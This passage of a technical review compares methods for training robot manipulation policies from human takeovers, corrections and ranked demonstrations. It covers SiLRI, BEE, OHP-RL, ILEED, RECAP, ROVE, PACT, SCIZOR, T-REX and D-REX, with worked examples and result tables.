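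Operators in the main experiments used the team's written procedure for takeovers. They were supposed to complete the first three to five episodes themselves, then let the robot fail if it strayed badly, stepping in early only after it had gone wrong twice in the same place. The team reports that nobody could follow these rules strictly.

### A separate weight for each direction

SiLRI averages the variation over all six dimensions, so it can't represent an operator who controls height precisely but rotates the gripper clumsily. BEE (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives each dimension its own weight.

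BEE starts with a frozen VLA model that proposes actions, and trains a small policy to adjust them. Another network, the correction model, predicts how a person would change each proposal and how much such changes usually vary. If $a_j$ is the robot's action in dimension $j$, $\hat a_j$ the predicted corrected action and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation, the deviation from human behaviour is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j-\hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

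where $D$ is the number of dimensions. A difference of 0.2 adds 4 to the sum if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.44 if it is 0.3. As in SiLRI, a learned multiplier for each state pushes the policy back when $\rho$ exceeds a limit.

Real corrections differ by direction. When people helped a robot plug in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent of the arm's seven joints as in the most consistent. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) found that, on three tasks, two or three directions in the seven-joint space accounted for 96 to 98% of the corrections' squared size. This shows which directions people correct in, but not how well they correct in them.

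With about 20 recorded episodes of corrections and a fixed amount of practice, BEE averaged 91.2% success on three real tasks and one simulated task. RLT, which also learns from corrections but doesn't model their variation, averaged 57.5%. Zhao, Yan and colleagues then replaced the separate weights with a single limit per state, much like SiLRI's. This made no difference on the charger task, where success was already close to its maximum, but it reduced success at hanging up a snack packet to far below full BEE's.

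This comparison is better evidence than SiLRI's own tests that the pattern of human variation matters, because the two versions differed only in how they used that pattern. But the team acknowledges that BEE's estimates are less reliable where corrections are sparse, and it has not yet tested the method with several operators.

### Consistent corrections can still be wrong

Both SiLRI and BEE treat consistency as a sign of quality, but an operator can make the same mistake every time. Suppose every takeover beside the hole starts with the operator holding the arm almost still. The average human action there is close to zero, and $\sigma$ is perhaps 0.02. SiLRI's tolerance of 0.22 then limits the policy to 47% of full speed when moving straight towards the hole. Above that speed, the multiplier keeps rising and pulls the policy back, even if the critic correctly rates full speed higher.

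More corrections from the same person would not help, since they would contain the same pause. Demonstrations that pass through the same spot without stopping would raise $\sigma$ and relax the limit only if there were enough of them. The original constraint is stricter than the working rule and would allow only 12% of full speed.

The opposite mistake is to treat useful variety as unreliability. The operator in the earlier example steers around an obstruction on either side, with a sideways action of −0.5 half the time and +0.5 the other half. If the other five dimensions have standard deviations of 0.02, the average $\sigma$ is 0.10 and the tolerance is 0.70. Both good routes have a squared distance of 0.25 from the average, which is within the tolerance, so SiLRI permits either one.

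However, the imitation term still pulls the policy towards the middle whenever the multiplier is above zero. A single Gaussian averages the operator's two good routes into a bad one between them, with a wide spread. The learner then has to use the critic to find a way around again.

SiLRI's policies finished faster than people did when inserting the USB plug and closing the bin, so its limit doesn't always keep the robot to the operator's pace. But a policy can speed up a slow human movement and still be unable to correct a consistent human mistake, so the speed results don't answer the objection.

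### Letting the critic judge the correction

One response is to ask directly whether the operator's action is better than the robot's. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use the critic for this. At each step of a takeover, their program stores both the operator's action $a^{\text{op}}$ and the action $a^{\text{rob}}$ that the robot had proposed. A small network called the gate outputs a weight $g(s)$ between 0 and 1. In takeover states, the gate learns to match the target

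$$g_{\text{target}}(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[Q(s,a^{\text{op}})-Q(s,a)]}},\qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)$$

Here $a$ comes from the current policy, because the stored robot action may come from a much older and worse one. In states from the robot's unaided driving, the gate learns to output 0. It then scales a loss that applies only to takeover states:

$$L_{\text{pref}}=g(s)\big(\lVert a-a^{\text{op}}\rVert-\lVert a-a^{\text{rob}}\rVert\big)$$

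This moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one, while an ordinary reinforcement learning loss moves it towards actions the critic rates highly.

Suppose the operator's hesitant action at step 55 has a Q-value of 0.70. If the untrained policy's action has a Q-value of only 0.30, the gate's target is 0.60. Once the policy learns an action with a Q-value of 0.78, the target falls to 0.48, which weakens the correction's influence. If all Q-values lie between 0 and 1, as the task reward alone would imply, the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so the critic can reduce a correction's influence but not eliminate it.

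Mo and colleagues compared the finished policies on three tasks with a real arm:

| Task | OHP-RL | SiLRI | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 100% | 100% | 98% | 64% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% | 12% |

OHP-RL was well ahead of SiLRI only on the ball task, where friction makes the ball's path hard to predict. Further tests on the bell task suggest that reducing the operator's influence in states the robot can handle alone mattered more to OHP-RL's success than using the critic's comparison to judge each correction. With a constant weight of 0.5, success fell to 76%. With a gate that learned a target of 0.5 in every takeover state, success was 100%. The full method also reached 100% and was faster, taking 2.4 seconds instead of 3.0.

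The sandbag task was a harsher test of imitation. Normally, the operator moved the arm back near a good path. In a second version, every correction moved the arm out of danger without advancing the task. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%.

Corrections that always retreat to safety could easily be consistent, and SiLRI would then copy them closely. Mo and colleagues did not measure how much the corrections varied, so another property of SiLRI's imitation term could explain the fall. Still, one would expect this kind of failure if consistency were a poor guide to quality. OHP-RL also dropped by 16 percentage points, so a critic gives only partial protection, and it needs training before its comparisons are informative.

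### Estimating each person's skill

When several people share supervision, pooling their corrections can hide useful differences. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, experts guided the robot away from where it was failing, while novices and intermediates often chose poorly aligned target positions, which led to unnecessary detours. If each correction were labeled with its operator's expertise, a learner could give the experts' corrections more weight.

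Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, show how to estimate skill without any ratings. Their method, ILEED, only needs to know who recorded each demonstration. It describes every person $i$ by a list of numbers $\omega_i$, roughly their ability at several hidden skills, and every state $s$ by a list $f(s)$ of how much each skill matters there. The person's expertise in that state is

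$$\rho_i(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\langle f(s),\,\omega_i\rangle}}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Expertise always lies between 0 and 1.

ILEED assumes that everyone aims for the same good action but that less skilled people scatter more widely around it. If the ideal policy's actions have mean $\mu(s)$ and variance $v(s)$, person $i$'s actions follow

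$$a\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu(s),\ \frac{v(s)}{\rho_i(s)}\right)$$

In the full method, the ideal policy can be a mixture of several such distributions, so it can represent more than one good route. Training adjusts the policy, the skill lists and the state descriptions together to make all the recorded actions as likely as possible.

In an invented example, the two hidden skills are moving freely and aligning precisely. Alignment matters most beside the hole, so $f(s)=(0.2,\,2)$ there. Ana's skills are $(1,\,1.5)$ and Ben's are $(2,\,-0.5)$. Multiplying each skill by its weight in $f(s)$ and adding the results gives 3.2 for Ana and −0.6 for Ben, which makes their expertise 0.96 and 0.35. Ben may be the better operator in open space, but beside the hole his actions have 2.7 times the variance of Ana's.

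The difference in variance works as a weight. For a single Gaussian, making the data as likely as possible means minimising squared errors multiplied by expertise. If Ana moves 0.10 to the side and Ben 0.40, a plain average would be 0.25, but ILEED's estimate of the ideal action is

$$\frac{0.96\times0.10+0.35\times0.40}{0.96+0.35}\approx0.18$$

Training repeats this with the new estimate. People whose actions lie close to the shared policy get higher expertise estimates, which bring the policy still closer to their actions.

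Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on recordings from six people who used a simulated arm to place a square nut on a rod. The dataset divides them into three pairs by skill. The researchers compared ILEED with behaviour cloning, using a network that retains information from earlier steps.

| Demonstrations from | ILEED | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Two worst operators | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| Two middling operators | 53.3% | 45.3% |
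| Two best operators | 72.7% | 66.0% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Knowing which person recorded each demonstration helped within each pair but made no difference with all six people, even though skill varied most in that group. The larger dataset may already have given ordinary cloning enough good examples. The version in this test gave each person a single expertise value because values that changed with the state had not improved the results. State-dependent values helped only in a simulated test with three artificial demonstrators, each expert at a different part of the task.

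On chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players correctly by strength without seeing their ratings. The absolute values of its skill estimates mean less, because different explanations can fit the same data. For example, an ideal variance of 0.010 with expertise of 0.5 predicts exactly the same actions as an ideal variance of 0.016 with expertise of 0.8. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the model can recover the ideal policy under certain conditions if it already has the correct state descriptions. Having more demonstrators makes those conditions easier to meet.

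ILEED also measures agreement, but between people. If five operators take the same detour and the sixth goes straight to the hole, the detour will probably dominate the shared policy, and the sixth operator may look unskilled. Novices who misjudge positions in the same way would cause the same problem. The paper acknowledges that its model covers only noisy actions, not other kinds of poor behaviour.

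The theory assumes that everyone visits every kind of state, which would be a further problem for takeovers because operators choose when to step in. An operator who takes over only in nearly hopeless situations could seem less skilled than a colleague who handles the easy ones. Full demonstrations mostly avoid this problem.

A learner can also judge demonstrations by how well the resulting policy performs, rather than by how much they agree with each other. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy on demonstrations weighted by confidence scores, and adjusts those scores using an outer loss that tracks the policy's performance. A demonstration that leads to a worse policy can then lose weight even if many others resemble it. The method learned successful policies even when none of the demonstrations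 was optimal, but it requires someone to supply a measure of performance.

### When the robot cannot explain a correction

People can also correct a robot by pushing on its arm, and several methods treat these pushes as evidence of what the person wants. One of them, StROL, uses stability analysis to make this learning more robust to noisy and suboptimal pushes, according to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026). But a push can also look like noise because the robot lacks the concept needed to understand it.

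Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well it can explain each input. The robot has a list of possible objectives $\theta$, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop, and each one assigns a cost $C_\theta(u)$ to a human input $u$. The probability of an input is

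$$P(u\mid\theta,k)=\frac{e^{-k\,C_\theta(u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{-k\,C_\theta(u')}}$$

with the sum running over the inputs the person could have given. The robot updates its beliefs about the objective and the confidence $k$ together. If $k$ is 0, all inputs are equally likely, whatever the person wants. If $k$ is large, the person nearly always chooses a low-cost input.

Suppose there are three possible pushes, which cost 0, 1 and 2 under some objective. With confidence $k=2$, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%, while with $k=0$ each has a probability of one third. A push with a cost of 0 is therefore evidence for this objective and for high confidence. If the person instead makes a push that costs 2 under every candidate objective, the robot's belief shifts towards $k=0$. At $k=0$ the push is equally likely under all the objectives, so it barely changes the robot's estimate of what the person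 wants.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with three demonstrations of moving a cup. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the robot identified the right objective with high confidence. After a real person's less exact version, it still identified the right objective, but with lower confidence. The third demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, an objective that was not on the robot's list. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the objectives it did have, at the lowest confidence levels.

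The robot can respond to low confidence by ignoring the correction or by asking the person to explain it. Ignoring it is reasonable if the person's hand slipped, because the robot avoids learning a false lesson. In the third demonstration, however, the person's movement was perfect and the robot's list was incomplete. The robot can't distinguish these cases by its confidence alone, so asking is safer when the person can answer.

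A robot can also be highly confident in a correction it has misinterpreted. If a person pushes it for a reason outside its list of objectives, one of the listed objectives may still fit the push fairly well, and the robot will treat the remaining mismatch as slight human noise. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the list grows, because a longer list can fit almost any single push. The robot would need many varied corrections from the same person to discover that no listed objective fits them all.

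## Which parts of an intervention episode should be discarded or penalised?

Instead of weighting every step, a learning method can also avoid copying some parts of an episode at all. In the peg episode, the obvious candidates are the robot's drift from step 40 to step 54 and the operator's hesitation from step 55 to step 61. Training can discard these steps or penalise them by using them as examples of what to avoid. Penalising them can teach the robot more, but it does more harm if the label is wrong.

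### Skipping the start of each takeover

Sirius discards the robot's errors by giving zero weight to the robot's last actions before a takeover. A similar cut can remove the operator's hesitation. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes how up to 96 robots trained a shared policy. The team prepared a starting policy by running HG-DAgger on several robots at once, and the robots later learned from their own attempts.

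This policy plans about a second ahead, in chunks of 30 actions. It trains on a chunk only if a person performed every action in it. It also skips chunks that begin in the first few steps of each takeover, because people often hesitate or move abruptly as they gain control.

In the peg episode, skipping the first seven starting points would make step 62 the first one used and remove the hesitation. Skipping only three would leave four chunks that begin with hesitation, while skipping 15 would lose eight good starting points from the insertion. As with EIL's window, the best number depends on the operator, but skipping too many here loses only a few good examples.

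The team also ignored the examples in each training batch that the policy predicted worst, after finding that 5 to 10% of examples had unusually large prediction errors. This second filter is riskier because large errors can come from blunders or from good responses that the policy hasn't learned yet, which are the corrections it most needs. The team warns that a large error doesn't prove that the person acted wrongly.

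With both filters, HG-DAgger raised average success over five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. The team reports no run without the filters, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from them. The filters don't always make takeover data safe to copy. When the takeovers came from a single robot, success fell from 63.3% to 1.7% at assembling a stool and from 15.8% to 0.8% at a phone-charging task. The team suspects that the policy overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, and cutting the start of each takeover would not fix that.

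### Labelling bad actions instead of deleting them

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, keeps the bad actions in the training data and gives the policy a label that marks them as bad. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a VLA model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

Each step costs the robot a reward of −1 until it succeeds, and failure brings a large extra penalty. A critic learns the value $V(s)$ of each state, which for a robot that reliably succeeds is minus the number of steps it still needs. RECAP then computes the advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps, meaning how much better it went than the critic predicted:

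$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

Suppose at step 40 of the peg episode the critic predicts that direct insertion will take 25 more steps, so the value is −25. After 15 steps of drift, it predicts that a prompt recovery will take 28 steps. The advantage of the drift is therefore −15 − 28 + 25 = −18. The operator then hesitates for seven steps and still has 28 to go, so the advantage of the hesitation is −7 − 28 + 28 = −7.

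RECAP compares each advantage with a threshold and adds either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions given their labels. When the robot works on its own, the input always contains the positive label, so the policy produces actions like those labelled positive in training.

RECAP makes one exception to this scoring and labels every human correction positive, whatever its advantage. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". But they also acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that takeovers mainly help to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. In the peg episode, RECAP would correctly label the drift negative, but it would label the hesitation positive despite its advantage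 of −7. A robot asked for positive actions beside the hole would then tend to hesitate.

On the espresso task and a task with varied laundry, RECAP still more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate by adding data from the robot's own practice. These gains don't show that trusting every correction was harmless, because much of the data contained no corrections. For box assembly, for example, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers.

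Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, a form of cloning that they regard as a kind of filter because it gives low-advantage actions little or no weight. With this method, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts with a reasonable success rate, but it was slow, completing far fewer items per hour than with RECAP. This supports keeping bad actions and labelling them. However, the practice data for that task came entirely from unaided attempts, so the comparison did not test how to handle poor corrections.

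### ROVE's three stages

ROVE uses the same kind of label but also judges the operator's actions, because steering a humanoid robot with dexterous hands is much harder than moving an arm with a 3D mouse. The operator wears a VR headset and controls the robot through motion capture. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the policy pauses while the operator tries to match the robot's pose. The match is never perfect, and the operator can't feel what the robot touches. Even skilled operators often begin by pulling the hand back or hesitating.

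ROVE therefore splits each episode into a rollout, in which the policy acts, an adaptation stage, in which the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery stage, which begins once the operator is making steady progress. The rewards are

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at success}\\ -500 & \text{if the robot fails alone}\\ -500 & \text{at the end of the adaptation stage}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

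with no discounting. An episode that needed a rescue thus contains a penalty as large as that for a failure, but the penalty comes before the recovery. The table gives the total reward from each step to the end of the peg episode, and what the total would be if the penalty came at the start of the takeover instead.

| Steps | What happens | Penalty at end of adaptation | Penalty at start of takeover |
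|---|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | Robot approaches well | −588 to −550 | −588 to −550 |
| 40–54 | Robot drifts | −549 to −535 | −549 to −535 |
| 55–61 | Operator hesitates | −534 to −528 | −534 at step 55, then −34 to −29 |
| 62–90 | Operator inserts by a detour | −28 to 0 | −28 to 0 |

The early penalty makes nearly all the hesitation look about as good as the recovery, while the late one makes it look as bad as the drift. But both give low totals to the sound approach in steps 1 to 39, so the critic has to learn from other episodes that the same approach can lead to quick success.

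An ordinary critic would learn the average outcome. Suppose that from some state half the recorded attempts finish with a total of −40, and the other half end with −500. The average is −270, although the recordings show that −40 is possible. ROVE's critic instead learns an expectile, a kind of average that counts errors in one direction more than errors in the other. If $\hat V$ is the target value, it minimises

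$$L=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}\{\hat V<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(\hat V-V(s)\big)^2$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$ both kinds of error count equally and the result is the ordinary average. With $\tau=0.9$, a target above the estimate counts nine times as much as one below it. The estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

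$$0.9\,(-40-V)=0.1\,(V+500)\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=-86$$

ROVE uses a milder $\tau$ of 0.7, which gives −178.

The optimism matters because failures lower the average so much that almost any other outcome looks good by comparison. If the example had a third, equally common outcome, a clumsy rescue that ends with −150, the ordinary average would be −230 and the rescue would beat it by 80. With $\tau=0.9$, the estimate would be about −92 and the rescue would fall short by 58. With ROVE's actual setting, the rescue would still beat the estimate by 16, so the critic reduces the apparent advantage of clumsy rescues but doesn't always make it negative.

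The targets come from 16-step segments. For each segment, $\hat V$ is the reward collected plus the critic's value estimate for the final state. Subtracting the critic's estimate for the starting state gives the segment's advantage, as in RECAP. ROVE labels the 30% of segments with the highest advantage positive and the rest negative, and applies the same rule to segments in which the operator was in control.

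When the robot acts, ROVE computes the policy's action under both the positive and negative labels. It then shifts from the negative action towards the positive one, possibly beyond it, so negative examples directly influence the robot's movements.

ROVE's critic estimates the value of a state without using the action as input, so it can also be trained on videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The team recorded 180 such videos per task, half of them failures. When trained without these videos, the critic gave too high a value to states in which the robot had only partly erased a whiteboard.

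### ROVE's results

The team tested ROVE on erasing marks from a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. Over three rounds of practice and retraining, each with 69 to 104 new episodes, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster. With 20 trials per policy on the whiteboard and 30 on the toaster, those gains are seven and nine extra successes.

HG-DAgger did worse than the starting policy on both tasks, despite training on additional human interventions. *ROVE* reports that its policy often hesitated, as one would expect if it had copied the adaptation stage, when people make their first moves after a takeover. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on those moves can make a policy worse.

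A filtered version of behaviour cloning also did worse than ROVE on average. It used the same critic but deleted the low-advantage segments and copied the rest. Since the main difference was how the two methods handled low-advantage segments, keeping them as negative examples, as ROVE does, worked better than deleting them.

ROVE also had a higher average success rate than RECAP, but RECAP used a different critic and labelled every correction after the adaptation stage positive, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. This labelling was more favourable to RECAP than its original rule, which would have labelled corrections from the adaptation stage positive too.

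Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover appears to reduce success by less than the 30 percentage points that *ROVE* reports on the whiteboard task, from 80% to 50%. The version with the early penalty also used segments of 50 steps instead of 16, and the longer segments alone cut success to 65%. With 50-step segments in both versions, the early penalty lowered success from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials out of 20. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time.

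Still, the argument for a late boundary is sound. A boundary set too early counts hesitation as part of a successful recovery, and an optimistic critic exaggerates that error, whereas a boundary set slightly too late makes training undervalue a few good recovery steps.

### Lowering the value of the robot's mistakes

PACT, which Liu and colleagues built on HIL-SERL, deals with the robot's part of the episode. It aims to prevent the robot's drift from getting credit for the operator's success.

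PACT first has to find the drift. Before practice begins, a small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate task progress, measured as the fraction of the demonstration that has passed, so it should output about 0.5 halfway through. After each successful episode with a takeover, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps, which is about three steps' worth of progress in a 65-step demonstration. The bad segment runs from that point until estimated progress rises three steps in a row, or until the step before the takeover if it never does.

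PACT then checks whether the critic agrees with the operator. At the first step of the takeover, $s_h$, it compares the operator's action with the one the policy would have taken:

$$A_{\text{cf}}=\max\big(0,\;Q(s_h,a^{\text{rob}})-Q(s_h,a^{\text{op}})\big)$$

If the critic rates the robot's action higher, PACT treats the difference as a measure of how wrong the critic is. It subtracts some of this difference from the target of every step in the bad segment, which runs from $t_a$ to $t_r$:

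$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a')-e^{-3(t_r-t)/(t_r-t_a)}A_{\text{cf}}$$

Here $a'$ is again the policy's own next action. Suppose PACT flags steps 40 to 54, and the critic rates the robot's next action at 0.60 and the operator's at 0.40. The target then drops by 0.20 at step 54, by about 0.045 at step 47 and by 0.01 at step 40. The early steps get a smaller correction because they are less clearly to blame, although ordinary updates can carry the lower values back to them.

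A second part of PACT trains the policy directly, pulling it towards the operator's action and pushing it away from the robot's.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. It also reduced the operator's share of the steps from 47.1% to 32.3% and average training time from 81 to 63 minutes.

| Task | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% |
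| Insert a block | 73% | 90% |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% |
| Pick up and place an aubergine | 55% | 70% |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% |

After 30 minutes of training on the insertion task, the full method succeeded 90% of the time. The success rate was 80% without the pull towards the operator's action and 60% without the lowered targets. Using lowered targets to assign blame therefore seems to matter more than imitating the operator, at least on this task.

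The progress network appears to find real mistakes. In the segments it flagged, the arm's direction of movement differed from that of the nearest demonstration by 64 to 83 degrees, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn that the network may fail on tasks with repeated movements or tasks where progress naturally goes backwards.

The data can't show whether PACT lowers the values by the right amount, because nobody knows what reward the robot would have earned without the operator's rescue. On all five tasks, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the reward that followed the flagged steps, by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's critic underestimated it, by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's average error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four of the tasks. Some underestimation is right, because the rescue earned that reward and the robot alone might have earned nothing.

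The correction also depends on the operator's action being better than the robot's, and *Q-OIL* found that it often isn't. PACT corrects how blame is assigned for the robot's errors but has no way to recognise the operator's errors. It is especially vulnerable to them because it uses only the first step of each takeover. In the peg episode, that is step 55, where the operator has just begun to hesitate. If the critic correctly rates the robot's action above the hesitation, PACT treats this rating as a mistake, lowers the values before the takeover and pulls the policy towards hesitating.

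### Letting a program choose what to delete

A curation program can divide an episode without relying on the takeover, by scoring every part of the recording and deleting the worst parts, whether the human or the robot was in control.

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate how much time normally passes between two camera images, then applies it to every two-second stretch of the data. If the images look only half a second apart, the robot has made little progress and the stretch scores badly. Each step's final score combines the scores of the stretches around it with the average for the whole episode, so a step from a generally clumsy episode is more likely to be deleted. A second filter deletes stretches whose images and actions nearly duplicate those of another stretch.

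This program could remove the drift in the peg episode, and perhaps a long hesitation, without needing to know when the takeover began. But the hesitation in that episode lasts only 0.7 seconds, so a two-second stretch containing it would still include about 1.3 seconds of progress, and the program might well leave it in.

In one test, SCIZOR deleted only 7.9% of the data from 1,500 real robot episodes with human takeovers, and average success over eight tasks rose by 32.9 percentage points to 79.6%. Deleting the same amount at random didn't help. A method that removes whole episodes did 19.2 points worse than SCIZOR, presumably because an episode can contain both a bad mistake and a useful recovery.

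Only part of this gain came from removing mistakes. With the same amount of data deleted, removing only slow stretches gave 64.2% and removing only duplicates gave 63.3%. Near-identical recordings of routine movements apparently did about as much harm as bad actions. The team reports no separate results for the operator's and the robot's mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well the program handles poor corrections.

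Zhang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs mostly good data and assumes steady progress, which takeovers may not show. An operator who backs the peg away from the hole, realigns it and tries again is doing the right thing, but the task appears to go backwards in the images. Progress is also slow when the operator moves carefully close to the hole. A newer curation method, *RoboDrop* (2026), raised average success on four real tasks from 35.00% to 63.75%, but its data were full demonstrations, which contain fewer such reversals.

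### Is it better to discard or to penalise?

The direct comparisons mostly favour keeping bad actions as negative examples. ROVE beat filtered cloning with the same critic, and RECAP beat advantage-weighted cloning with the same data. A policy trained only on good actions may not learn which nearby actions are bad, and in a tight space the difference between good and bad actions can be small.

A learner can also use failures without penalising any particular action. After its HG-DAgger stage, *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained only on the robots' successful attempts, but used the failed ones to choose which parts of those successes to train on more often. It took up to three seconds from just before the end of each failure and found the ten most similar stretches among the successes. With 16 robots on a phone-packing task, this gave 86.7% success, compared with 64.2% when training sampled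 the successes evenly. The paper tested the method only on attempts without takeovers. It would suit takeovers too, since a failed insertion could be used to find successful ones without anyone having to decide which step caused the failure. The method needs successes that resemble the failures, and with only eight robots it made the policy worse on two tasks.

Penalties depend on a critic to distinguish good actions from bad, and each of these critics makes systematic mistakes. ROVE's critic overrated half-finished work until it was trained on human videos, and PACT's may attribute an operator's hesitation to the robot. The rarest recoveries are the most likely to be wrongly penalised, because the critic has little evidence about the states they pass through. Filters can also discard these recoveries, as in the example of backing away from the hole. But discarding a good example usually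 leaves the policy unchanged, whereas penalising it pushes the policy away from the right action. Discarding is therefore safer when the only evidence against a step is its position in the episode. Penalties make more sense once there are enough successes and failures from similar states to compare.

Clean corrections don't need any parts discarded or penalised. *I3L* (Ai, Luey et al., 2026) compared several methods on two simulated household tasks in which a person decided when to take over and a program carried out the correction. Plain HG-DAgger had the highest final success rates, 92.8% and 90.0%, ahead of Sirius, cloning of all the data, and a method that learns small adjustments to a fixed policy. The program never hesitated, so its corrections contained nothing to remove.

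The same team then used HG-DAgger with human corrections, and it succeeded at least 90% of the time on each of six real tasks. Their operators held a pair of motorised arms (one for the single-armed robot) that copied the robot's movements while the policy was in control, so the controls already matched the robot's pose when an operator touched the grip to take over. ROVE's operators had to match that pose with their own bodies. The controls probably explain part of the difference between HG-DAgger's success here and its failure on the humanoid, though Ai and colleagues didn't measure hesitation. Better controls would leave less hesitation to filter out, but they wouldn't help an operator notice a mistake sooner.

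## Can a robot learn from ranked examples to do better than all of them?

Methods that copy corrections tend to stall near the operator's level, and most methods that exceed it need a task reward. Ranked examples offer another way to exceed it. Suppose a robot has recordings of three flawed attempts at the peg insertion. One seats the peg at step 90 after a detour, one wanders longer and seats it at step 120, and one never seats it. Ranking them gives some information about what makes an attempt better, in this case less time spent away from the hole. A robot that learns this as a reward can search for the attempt that scores highest, which may be a direct insertion at step 65 that nobody has recorded.

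### Learning a reward from a ranking

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to give every state a reward $\hat r(s)$. An attempt's predicted return is the sum of these rewards over its states, and better attempts should get higher predicted returns. Training minimises the sum of $-\ln P$ over all ranked pairs, where $P$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct order. $P$ is calculated with the Bradley-Terry model, which LfDI also uses to rank driving segments by delay, but with costs instead of predicted returns. If the network predicts a return of 3 for the better attempt and 1 for the worse one, $P$ is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1})$, or 0.88, and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss.

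Older methods infer a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so they reproduce the demonstrator's faults. They could even produce a reward of zero everywhere, since every attempt is optimal under it, but ranking just one attempt above another rules that reward out.

T-REX gets thousands of training pairs from a few recordings by comparing short clips. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward. For the main test, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 attempts at each of eight Atari games by partly trained programs and ranked them by true score. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. With recordings of human novices, also ranked by true score, it beat the best one in three of five games.

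### Making a ranking out of noise

It takes time to rank attempts, and they may be too similar to rank. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, automated the ranking with D-REX. It first trains a policy by cloning the demonstrations, then runs that policy while replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse performance, so it ranks each run above all the noisier ones and gives the ranked runs to T-REX. For the Atari games, it turned ten demonstrations into 100 ranked runs at five noise levels.

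Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees the new policy will beat the demonstrator:

$$V^{*}-V^{\text{dem}}>d+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. On the right, $e$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and $d$ measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's in the features that make up the reward.

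In the peg episode, with a discount factor of 0.97, going straight in from step 40 was worth 0.47 and the actual episode 0.22, a shortfall of 0.25. If the learned reward is never off by more than 0.003, the last term is 0.20, which leaves 0.05 for $d$. This condition is demanding when the reward for success is 1, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so a policy can beat the demonstrator without meeting it. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, though D-REX needs a demonstrator good enough for the clone to clearly beat random actions.

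The table compares scores on some of the games. The two methods started from different demonstrations, so only the comparison within each method is fair.

| Game | Best example for T-REX | T-REX | Best example for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
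| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated robots. All the T-REX and D-REX scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

### Measuring how much the noise hurts

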